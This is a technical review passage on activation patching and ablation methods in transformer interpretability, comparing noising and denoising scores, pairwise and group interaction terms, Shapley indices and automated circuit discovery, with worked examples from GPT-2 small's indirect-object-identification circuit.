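The residual stream carries other information past every component. For an attention head, this bypass consists of the incoming stream and the outputs of the other heads in the layer. For an MLP, it is the stream that the MLP itself took as input. Write r for the bypass and h for the component's output on the clean prompt, and r′ and h′ for their values on the corrupted prompt. Later layers then receive:

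- r + h in the clean run
- r + h′ in the noising run
- r′ + h in the denoising run
- r′ + h′ in the corrupted run

Both scores measure the effect of moving between h′ and h, but noising measures it with r in place, while denoising measures it with r′ in place. Because later layers are nonlinear, the two effects can differ for any attention head or MLP.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" because the bypass keeps its corrupted value, so the clean prompt can influence the output only through the component. But the PIE, like the noising effect, measures the component's importance in only one context. If a researcher swaps the "clean" and "corrupted" labels on the prompts, the two scores trade places with their signs reversed, and the interaction stays the same.

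### Heads that look different in each direction

The PIE and NIE can differ greatly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. For name mover 9.9 (L9H9 in their notation), inserting the head's clean output into a run on a corrupted prompt, which mentions neither Mary nor John, raised the logit difference by an average of 2.575 (the PIE). Replacing the same output in the clean run lowered the logit difference by an average of only 0.294 (the NIE), so the interaction was 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. The smaller effect in the clean run is what one would expect if other components compensate. The head ranks first of 144 by denoising and twelfth by noising.

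| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
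| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising underestimates the importance of heads whose work other heads can replace. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising. Name mover 9.6 ranks even lower under noising, third from the bottom and next to the negative name movers, because patching it in the clean run improves the model's performance. Ranking heads by the absolute size of the effect would put 9.6 ninth, but a researcher would still conclude that it works against the right answer.

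Denoising underestimates the importance of heads that depend on others. The published circuit contains 26 heads. Its nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 does by denoising. S-inhibition head 8.6 ranks first by noising and 133rd by denoising. These heads help the model work out which name to avoid, and their signal is useful only if later heads have Mary and John to choose between. The corrupted prompt repeats no name and contains neither Mary nor John, so restoring one such head has almost no effect.

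A positive or negative interaction does not identify a head's role by itself. Negative name mover 10.7 has a positive interaction, as the duplicate-token heads do, although it lowers the right name's logit and they help to raise it. Three of the eight backup heads do not have a negative interaction at all. The averages also conceal wide variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs was larger than the average PIE itself. (Tests that patch heads together can show which partner an interaction involves.)

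Noising and denoising also give different results outside the IOI task. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) scores whole layers on 71 prompt pairs. Attention layer 24 ranked highest on average, but noising it disrupted the behaviour much more than denoising restored it. The paper interprets this to mean that the layer is more necessary than sufficient. If both scores use the same scale, the gap is also a positive interaction, meaning that the layer's clean output has more effect when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt.

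### When the two directions agree

The size of the interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the later layers curve. Let δ_M = M(a) − M(a′) be the change in the component's output and δ_B = r − r′ the change in the bypass. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the readout. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

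**|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × the largest value of ‖∇²Ψ‖.**

The double bars denote size, and ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope of Ψ changes. The maximum is over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs. If Ψ is affine on that parallelogram (a linear function plus a constant), its second derivatives are zero, so the interaction is also zero, however different the prompts are.

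An example with scalars in place of vectors shows why similar prompts hide the interaction. Suppose the readout is z + z², where z is the component's output plus the bypass, and both are 0 on the corrupted prompt. If both are 1 on the clean prompt, the readout is 6 in the clean run, 2 in each patched run and 0 in the corrupted run. The PIE is then 2, the NIE is 4 and the interaction is 2. If both are 0.1 on the clean prompt, the readouts are 0.24, 0.11, 0.11 and 0, so the PIE is 0.11, the NIE is 0.13 and the interaction is 0.02. In the same network, more similar prompts shrink the interaction by a factor of 100 but the PIE by a factor of only about 18.

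Depth may also matter. The three circuit heads in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 small, have interactions of 0.002, 0.015 and 0.021. Only one MLP and the final normalisation come after them, so there are few nonlinear steps where their outputs could combine with anything else.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of heads across several tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The corrupted prompt changes the last two digits of the first year to 01.

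| Task | Model | Change between prompts | Rank correlation of PIE and NIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Year ending becomes 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
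| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | Year ending becomes 01 | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small use the same model and task, so the drop in correlation from 0.919 to 0.509 comes from the different corrupted prompts. The correlations cover every head, including many with almost no effect in either direction, so some of the disagreement may be about the order of heads that no researcher would select. However, the table of IOI heads shows disagreement among the top-ranked heads too.

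### Benchmarks without interactions

Researchers can check a method for finding components only if they already know which components matter. *Tracr* (2023) compiles human-readable programs into transformers, so the correct circuit is known from the start. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can produce an interaction only if a later operation combines its output with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts.

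Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. For most of these programs, noising and denoising are interchangeable. A method that relies on additive effects can therefore score perfectly on a benchmark made of such programs and still misrank heads in GPT-2.

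In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) make the related objection that most weights and activations in compiled models are zero, unlike those of models that learn from data. They instead train transformers to carry out the same programs. During training, patching a component in the circuit must change the output as it would in the program, and patching any other component must leave the output unchanged. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary models.

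Models with more realistic weights can still have unrealistic interactions between components. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues trained their 16 main models until every such patch on the validation data gave the required output. The interaction formula uses two ordinary runs and two such patches, so on those data the trained models should give the same four answers as the program. Their internal scores may still interact in ways that do not change the answers. However, training would treat a backup that hid a patch's effect as an error, so these models are unlikely to reproduce the self-repair found in GPT-2.

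### What a corrupted prompt can reveal

Since patching traces only the difference between two prompts, a prompt about Angela Merkel and another about Joe Biden can help to find the components that distinguish the two people. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the same pair will miss components that merely register that the answer should be a country. They list what different changes to an IOI sentence can trace, starting from a clean prompt with the names in the order John, Mary, John:

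| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | The right answer's identity and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | The right answer's identity, with its position fixed |
| John, Mary, Alice | Whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

One recommendation is to use small changes between the two prompts when exploring, because these narrow down what each component tracks, and wide changes when confirming that a proposed circuit is complete.

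Zhang and Nanda (2023) show in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of second prompt can change which components are detected. They denoised one head at a time in GPT-2 small and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected only one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the first two names but not the third, they detected all three with almost every variant of the method.

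Activations in the rest of the model can affect a denoising score even when the same components receive clean activations. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either by changing a name or by adding random noise to the vector that represents it. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 104% of the lost logit difference after the name change, but only 49% after the noise. On clean prompts, the name movers placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they placed 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the name movers in a way that restoring the S-inhibition heads can't repair.

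An interaction may be near zero because the component acts independently of the rest of the model, or because the prompts are too similar to show the dependence. In the IOI task, swapping the two names almost eliminates the interaction, and the noising and denoising rankings nearly match. But a name still repeats in both prompts, so the prompts differ little in what repetition-detecting components respond to. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, despite the close agreement between rankings, noising with these prompts leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the prompts use unrelated names.

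One remedy is to use several kinds of corrupted prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses one set that changes the correct answer's symbol and another that changes its content. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the corrupted prompts for each test question because these prompts largely define the task. This makes methods comparable, but it also determines which components and interactions they can find.

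### Patching compared with ablation

Patching and ablation can disagree even when there is no interaction at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network that chooses between two answers. In this network:

- Each component, or carrier, adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, in an amount that depends on the prompt.
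- Removing one carrier leaves the others and the rest of the network unchanged.
- A linear function of the total, plus a constant, gives a score, and the sign of the score determines the answer.

Let c(x) be one carrier's contribution to the score on prompt x. Patching the carrier's activation from a donor prompt A into a receiver prompt B changes the score by c(A) − c(B), while ablating the carrier on B changes it by −c(B). Patching therefore measures how much the contribution differs between the prompts, and either effect can be large while the other is small.

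Suppose two carriers each contribute 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, and nothing else affects the score, so the score is 2 on A and −1 on B. Patching either carrier from A into B gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating either one on B gives −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Either carrier is therefore sufficient to change the answer under patching, but neither is necessary to preserve it under ablation. The interaction is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 0, so comparing noising with denoising would reveal nothing unusual.

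Patching can also miss a carrier that ablation detects. If a carrier contributes −2 on both prompts, patching it has no effect because the inserted value equals the original, but ablating it changes the score by 2.

The results differ because patching replaces the component's value with its value from another prompt, whereas ablation puts nothing in its place. Khemais ablates by editing the model's weights, but this doesn't cause the difference, since removing a direction from a single component's activation has exactly the same effect as removing it from the weights that carry the activation into the residual stream.

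Khemais also trained small transformers on a recall task in which a marker shows whether the model should look up a displayed symbol directly or decode it first. In one model, a search found a single MLP whose activation was enough to switch the answer. Patching it changed the model's top answer in 17 of 20 new prompt pairs. After Khemais ablated the weights of the same MLP, the model still answered 57% of prompts correctly. The disagreement between patching and ablation is milder here than in the worked example, because the ablation did cause many errors. The result comes from one small model on an artificial task.

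Self-repair shows that real transformers break the assumption that removing one carrier leaves the others unchanged. Khemais measured the resulting error, in logits, for 39 combinations of ablated components in five trained networks. The larger the error, the less often the additive model predicted the edited network's answer, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In the first 14 combinations, a gap in the size of the error seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones, but the gap disappeared when Khemais tested the other 25. A larger error is therefore a sign that the additive model is less reliable, but these results give no threshold below which the model is safe to use.

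## Testing components in pairs and groups

Single-component tests can give a redundant component the same score as an irrelevant one. The single-component interaction term (INT) can show that a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but not which other components are responsible. A researcher has to change components together to identify the ones responsible.

### How the effects of a group add up

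Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a group equals the sum of the single effects plus a term for every pair, every triple and every larger subset. Write Y(∅) for the readout of the clean run, Y(A) for the readout after noising A, and Y(A, B) for the readout after noising both. For two components,

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + pair term,

so that

**pair term = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅).**

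The pair term also equals the change in A's effect when B is already noised, and the change in B's effect when A is already noised. The term for a larger subset is what remains of its joint effect after subtracting the terms for all its smaller subsets. A group of ten heads has 10 single effects, 45 pair terms and 968 terms for larger subsets.

The sign convention is the reverse of the one for the single-component term. Redundancy gives a negative INT but a positive pair term, as the three rules from the earlier example show:

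| Rule | Effect of A | Effect of B | Joint effect | Pair term | Earlier interaction formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Testing in pairs can also miss interactions among three components. Suppose any one of three components is enough to produce an output of 1. Noising one or two of them changes nothing, so every single effect and every pair term is zero. Noising all three reduces the output to 0, and the triple term accounts for the whole effect of 1.

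A researcher can get around this by treating several components as a single unit. The interaction term between a head and a group then includes every pairwise and larger interaction term that involves the head and at least one member of the group. Measuring it takes only four readouts, but the researcher can't tell from them which members are responsible.

### Which IOI heads depend on each other

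Vaidyanathan and colleagues used this approach to test whether the backup name movers in GPT-2 small respond to the loss of the three name movers. They ablated each head by noising it, using the same prompts as before. The table shows the effect of ablating each backup, first with the name movers intact and then with all three ablated.

| Backup head | Effect, name movers intact | Effect, name movers ablated | Term with all three name movers | Term with 9.9 alone |
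|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 | 0.008 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.146 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.017 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 | −0.014 |
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 | 0.050 |

Head 10.2 (L10H2 in their notation) behaves as a backup should. Its effect rises from +0.05 to +0.31 when the name movers are removed, which gives a term of +0.26. Head 11.2 changes even more, from working against the right answer to supporting it. Testing 11.2 with only name mover 9.9 would have shown no sign of this change.

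The effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 barely change, although these are three of the four backups that most resemble name movers. All three have a negative INT, which usually suggests redundancy, but the dependence it detects can involve anything that bypasses the head, not just the name movers. The table shows total effects, so the result doesn't contradict Gong and colleagues' finding that the eight backups' combined direct contribution nearly tripled after the same removal.

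The S-inhibition heads show the opposite pattern with the heads that feed them. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative terms, from −0.004 to −0.503. The most negative is between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Ablating 5.5 alone causes a loss of 1.08 logits, but only 0.58 if 8.6 is already ablated, because much of 5.5's contribution reaches the output through 8.6.

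However, a positive term does not always mean redundancy. The S-inhibition heads have positive terms with both negative name movers, and the term between 8.6 and 10.7 is +0.63. Head 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 without 8.6. The term is positive because the effect of 10.7 becomes less negative, even though the two heads are not substitutes. The interpretation of a pair term therefore depends on the signs of the single effects.

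Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both kinds of dependence among the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. Earlier work described these MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. MLP 0 has negative pair terms with the next three MLPs, as expected in a chain. But ablating MLP 1 alone lowers the readout by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 alone lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. This positive pair term means that each partly compensates for the other, so their individual scores understate their joint effect.

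### Ablating larger groups

Similar tests in other models are harder to interpret. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identifies the five strongest induction heads in each of several models. These heads help a model predict text that repeats an earlier passage. Ablating all five removed 3.6% to 63.7% of the model's gain from repetition, with the smallest effects in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large.

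The paper also ablated a wider community of heads, with and without those five. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, their effect plus the effect of the rest of the community was well over the effect of the whole community. This suggests that the two groups need each other, or that there is a ceiling on the effect, since neither group can remove much more than all of the gain. The paper calls the result overlap, which could be read as the groups backing each other up, but the separate effects of backups would add up to less than their joint effect.

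Large groups also make fair comparisons difficult. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads. A control group from the same layers, which had to share 222 heads with the community, removed 90.5% of the gain.

The choice of output measure can make independent components appear to interact. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user), ablates pairs of heads, compares each joint effect with the sum of the single effects, and classes three heads as mutually substitutable. It measures effects by the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after ablation, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in logits. If removing either of two heads shifts the logits by the same small amount, and removing both doubles that shift, the divergence quadruples. The joint effect is then twice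 the sum of the single effects, even though the heads' contributions to the logits add. Comparing changes in logits would avoid this problem.

Joint testing also does not remove the disagreement between patching and ablation. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports sizeable interactions between components in different layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter pretrained model. It also compares joint patching with joint ablation of the same components and finds that the two effects differ by 0.224 to 0.852 in all five test cases.

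### States that single-site patching never reaches

More single-component data cannot always make up for missing joint tests. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains why by looking at the internal states that an experiment produces. The paper uses "site" to mean a place where the experimenter replaces an output.

Suppose A feeds B, and the numbers a and b describe their outputs. Both are 0 in the clean run, and B computes b = 2a unless it is patched. Patching A produces states (a, b) such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), because B recomputes. Patching B produces states such as (0, 3), because A comes earlier and keeps its clean value. Whatever values the experimenter tries, patching only A or only B always produces a state where b = 2a or a = 0.

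One hypothesis is that the readout is a + b, and another is that it is a + b + a(b − 2a). The product term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 2a, so the hypotheses agree on every state that single-site patching can reach.

| State (a, b) | How to reach it | a + b | a + b + a(b − 2a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Clean run | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | Patch A and let B recompute | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | Patch B | 3 | 3 |
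| (1, 0) | Patch A and hold B at its clean value | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 3) | Patch both | 4 | 5 |

The difference matters when someone reuses B's score at a different value of A. When A is clean, patching B from 0 to 3 raises the readout by 3 under both hypotheses. When a = 1, the same patch raises it by 3 under the additive hypothesis (from 1 to 4) but by 6 under the other (from −1 to 5).

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single-site patching misses when each connection is affine, like the one above, and the readout can be any polynomial of degree three or less. With k sites, single-site patching can determine at most 3k + 1 independent quantities, but the number of coefficients in the polynomial grows much faster with k.

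| Sites | Coefficients to determine | Quantities single-site patching fixes | Share it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

Testing every combination of four values per site would determine all the coefficients, but this requires 16 joint states for two sites and 1,024 for five. The percentages also depend on the type of connection. In the idealised two-site cases that Kadu and colleagues analyse, a term can go undetected behind a normalisation step only if its degree is five or more, and no polynomial term can go undetected behind a softmax.

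Trained models do not follow exact lines, so the researchers examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, across five tasks. In each run, they patched the outputs of two attention layers and summarised each output by how strongly it favoured one answer token over another. Single-site patching could distinguish every pair of cubic hypotheses in all 185 runs, but often only weakly. They used the single-site states to work out which product term would be hardest to see. In 171 runs, the mean square of this term was more than ten times larger on joint states than on single-site states, so its typical size was more than three times larger. In 180 runs, the ratio of the two mean squares was higher than for 95% of randomly chosen terms.

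This is evidence about how visible such an interaction would be, not about whether the models contain one. Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after collecting and inspecting the runs, many of which share prompts. The range of replacement values also matters. Their single-site patches went past the other prompt's activation by half the distance between the prompts, and equally far in the opposite direction. When the joint patches stopped at the other prompt's activation, 105 of the 185 runs seemed to contain a term that joint patching constrained less well. Using the same range for both reduced that number to 9. (Their reporting checklist comes up under choosing tests.)

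### The four-point test

The missing states suggest a direct test of whether B's effect stays the same after A changes. The four-point contrast, T, has the same form as the earlier interaction formula. It subtracts B's effect while A is clean from B's effect after A has changed:

**T = [Y(A changed, B changed) − Y(A changed, B clean)] − [Y(A clean, B changed) − Y(A clean, B clean)].**

The experimenter sets B's output in every run, so changing A cannot affect it. If T is zero, replacing B's output has the same effect whether A is clean or changed. In the table of states above, T is 4 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 0 for the additive hypothesis and 5 + 1 − 3 + 0 = 3 for the other hypothesis.

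Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the IOI circuit, with four S-inhibition heads as A and three name movers as B. After they excluded runs that failed to execute or whose joint readouts barely varied, 31 of the 36 combinations of head pair and prompt remained, each with 256 joint states. In the median run, the name mover's effect shifted by 2.62% of its usual size when the S-inhibition head changed. This figure is a root mean square over the 256 states, but the largest contrast within a run was typically 17.4% of the name mover's effect.

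They then registered their criteria and repeated the test on 24 new prompts built from eight sentence templates. The contrast stayed below both size limits in all eight templates. One limit was 1% of the full range of readouts that patching the name mover could produce. That range was about 6.5 times the name mover's typical effect in the original runs, so the limit allowed a contrast of up to about 6.5% of that effect.

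The plan also included a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task. Most of the contrasts for those heads were too close to numerical noise to measure reliably, so the comparison was inconclusive. Because the plan required every criterion to pass, Kadu and colleagues call the whole result exploratory.

They also tested whether a model fitted to single-site data could replace the extra runs. A cubic polynomial fitted to those data predicted the contrasts with a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 logits when predicting zero.

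### Why small and large interactions can both be true

The change of 2.62%, the pair terms of half a logit, and the INT of −2.281 for name mover 9.9 come from tests that hold different things fixed, so they do not necessarily conflict.

In a hypothetical example, an S-inhibition head's signal is 1 in the clean run and 0 when the head is ablated. The name mover writes twice that signal, and the readout equals what the name mover writes.

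| Change | Readout if the name mover recomputes | Readout if the experimenter fixes the name mover's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| S-inhibition head ablated | 0 | 2 |
| Name mover ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |

The pair term uses the middle column and equals 0 + 0 − 0 − 2 = −2. The four-point test uses the last column and equals 0 − 2 − 0 + 2 = 0. The pair term is −2 because either ablation removes the same signal, so adding the single effects counts it twice. It does not come from a nonlinear combination of the two outputs, since every step in this example is linear.

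The IOI circuit appears to have this kind of dependence, because S-inhibition heads influence which name the name movers attend to. Kadu and colleagues deliberately exclude this influence, so their result concerns how the rest of the model combines the two outputs once both are set. It does not show how much an S-inhibition head changes what a name mover writes.

INT for head 9.9 also differs because changing the prompt alters everything that bypasses the head, whereas the four-point test changes one S-inhibition head and keeps the prompt fixed. A name mover's effect can stay almost the same under that smaller change and still depend heavily on the prompt as a whole.

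### The cost of testing every subset

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. Measuring the interaction between the heads in every pair takes 10,441 runs per prompt, including the clean run and the 144 single ablations. The heads also form 487,344 triples, and 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) subsets in total. Testing every pair takes far more runs when the components are smaller, since the 11,008 neurons in a single MLP layer of Llama-7B form about 61 million pairs.

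Researchers therefore need a way to choose which combinations to test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest grouping components by function, as Wang and colleagues did by hand for the IOI circuit, but automating this remains future work. Testing components as a group also makes it harder to tell which of them matter.

Another approach is to ablate many components at once and vary which ones. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that ablating single heads barely changed the logit difference on most samples. Its method ablates 75% of the heads together to estimate how much each one matters. Ablation ratios above 50% identified smaller sets of heads that reproduced the behaviour equally well. Removing most of the heads makes it harder for the others to compensate, but each head's effect is then measured in a heavily damaged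 model.

### Averages over subsets

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each component one score that takes all the subsets into account. Imagine switching the components on one at a time. A component's Shapley value is the average increase in the readout when it is switched on, taken over every possible order. With two components, A's value is

½ × [Y(A on, B off) − Y(A off, B off)] + ½ × [Y(A on, B on) − Y(A off, B on)].

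This is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 under the AND rule and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 under the OR rule. It is also 0.5 under the sum rule. The values always add up to the joint effect, so they are useful for dividing credit, but here they don't show whether the components interact.

An exact calculation requires every subset of components, or 4,096 subsets for the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) uses an approximation that adds each head's own term to half the sum of its pair terms and ignores larger subsets. This would miss the three-way redundancy described earlier.

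A related measure, the Shapley interaction index, scores a pair of components instead of a single one. It averages the pair's interaction over the possible states of all the other components. Researchers usually read a positive score as cooperation (synergy) and a negative score as substitution (redundancy). Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that one signed number cannot represent all of this information.

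Their proof uses three inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A random bit replaces any unknown input, so if one or more are unknown, the expected output is ½ and the inputs are informative only together. For any pair, the interaction is zero if the third input is unknown, and the output minus ½ if it is known. The index averages the two cases, giving +¼ when the output is 1 and −¼ when it is 0. Under the usual interpretation, the same pair would cooperate on half of the input combinations and substitute for each other on the rest. Other indices keep three-way effects separate and give every pair a score of zero.

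Aghilar and colleagues object to reports that give only one number per pair. They recommend recording two: the strongest cooperation and the strongest substitution that the pair shows in any context. They do not claim that every system behaves like this example, and a researcher who also measured the triple term would find the missing effect.

They tried this on ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, mean-ablating each of their 1,024 subsets. Each pair of heads has 256 contexts, one for each combination of the other eight heads. The table shows averages over the pairs in each category and over five sets of prompts.

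| Heads in the pair | Pairs | Cooperation | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The results agree with the pair terms of Vaidyanathan and colleagues once the signs are aligned. Induction heads and S-inhibition heads depend on each other, while duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 substitute for each other, as expected of two routes that carry the same repeated name. Reporting cooperation and substitution separately can help. For the name movers, subtracting substitution from cooperation leaves 0.107, the same score as for pairs that cooperate weakly and never substitute. Aghilar and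 colleagues describe pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but in their own figures cooperation is stronger than substitution for both name movers and S-inhibition heads.

The contributions of individual heads vary just as widely. Restoring name mover 9.6 lowered the logit difference by 1.21 in its least favourable context and raised it by 0.19 in its most favourable one. The contribution of S-inhibition head 8.6 ranged from 0.32 to 1.82. These are extremes over many subsets, including some with nearly all ten heads ablated, so they may be weak evidence about how the intact model works. Taking a maximum over 256 contexts also tends to pick out noise.

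### Synergy in recorded activity

Some studies use "synergy" and "redundancy" for a different kind of measurement. They record the activity of heads in an intact model and calculate how much information the heads share. This measures statistical dependence, which does not determine whether the heads' effects add.

Bouchaffra's pair terms are of this kind. He ran GPT-2 and BERT, among other models, on 500 maths problems and recorded which token each head attended to most at each position. The term for a pair is the mutual information between the two heads' attention patterns. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the term cannot show cooperation. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair scored about 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500, which is the highest value 500 examples can give. Two unrelated heads would also reach this score if each head produced a different pattern for every problem,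 so the score is not good evidence that the heads are redundant.

Bouchaffra then used the shortcut to choose which heads to remove from GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When he removed 12% or fewer, random removal sometimes did better. The scores may help with pruning, but the experiment does not test whether the pair terms describe interactions.

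Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded the size of each head's output while models generated 100 tokens. They estimated synergy, the information about later activity that was available only from two heads together. In several model families, synergy was highest in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the early and late ones. This pattern was absent at the start of training. The recordings omit the direction of each output, so two heads that write opposite vectors can have identical recordings.

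Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the importance of these heads in separate intervention experiments. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on a maths benchmark more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. These experiments compare groups of heads. To find out whether two heads with high synergy also interact causally, a researcher would still have to ablate each one alone, ablate both, and compare the effects.

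## Building a circuit from single-component scores

GPT-2 small's 144 heads have too many subsets to test them all, and most circuit searches choose among far more parts because they treat a circuit as a set of edges. An edge carries one component's output to one later component, so patching it changes what that component receives without changing what the first component sends to others. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small when each head has separate query, key and value inputs. Automated methods search these edges by greedy pruning, gradient estimates or learned masks, and each approach relies on independence at a different point.

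### Greedy pruning

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which tests one edge at a time:

1. Start with every edge in the circuit, and sort the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, replace the clean activation on one incoming edge with its value from a corrupted prompt.
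3. Measure how much further this moves the output distribution from the full model's, using the KL divergence.
4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Continue with the remaining edges.

ACDC runs each test with all earlier removals still in place, so it never adds up scores from the intact model. But it considers each edge only once. Suppose edges A and B feed a component under the OR rule. If ACDC tests A first, removing it changes nothing, so ACDC discards A and must then keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. The search order therefore involves an independence assumption, because ACDC treats its decision about each edge as final, whatever happens to the edges it tests later.

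On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. Conmy and colleagues also report that the results were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts and, in one case, changed with the order of the search.

### Gradient estimates

ACDC needs a separate test for every edge. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects from gradients. If x is a component's clean activation and x′ its corrupted one, then

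**estimated effect = (x′ − x) × slope of the readout at x.**

For vectors, the multiplication is a dot product. A single backward pass gives the slopes for the whole model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same formula to edges, ranks them by the size of the estimate and keeps the top k.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) assumes additive effects twice. Its linear approximation assumes that the metric's slope stays the same as an edge's activation changes from its clean value to its corrupted value, with every other edge held at its clean value. Ranking edges by score then assumes that the value of a set of edges is the sum of their individual scores.

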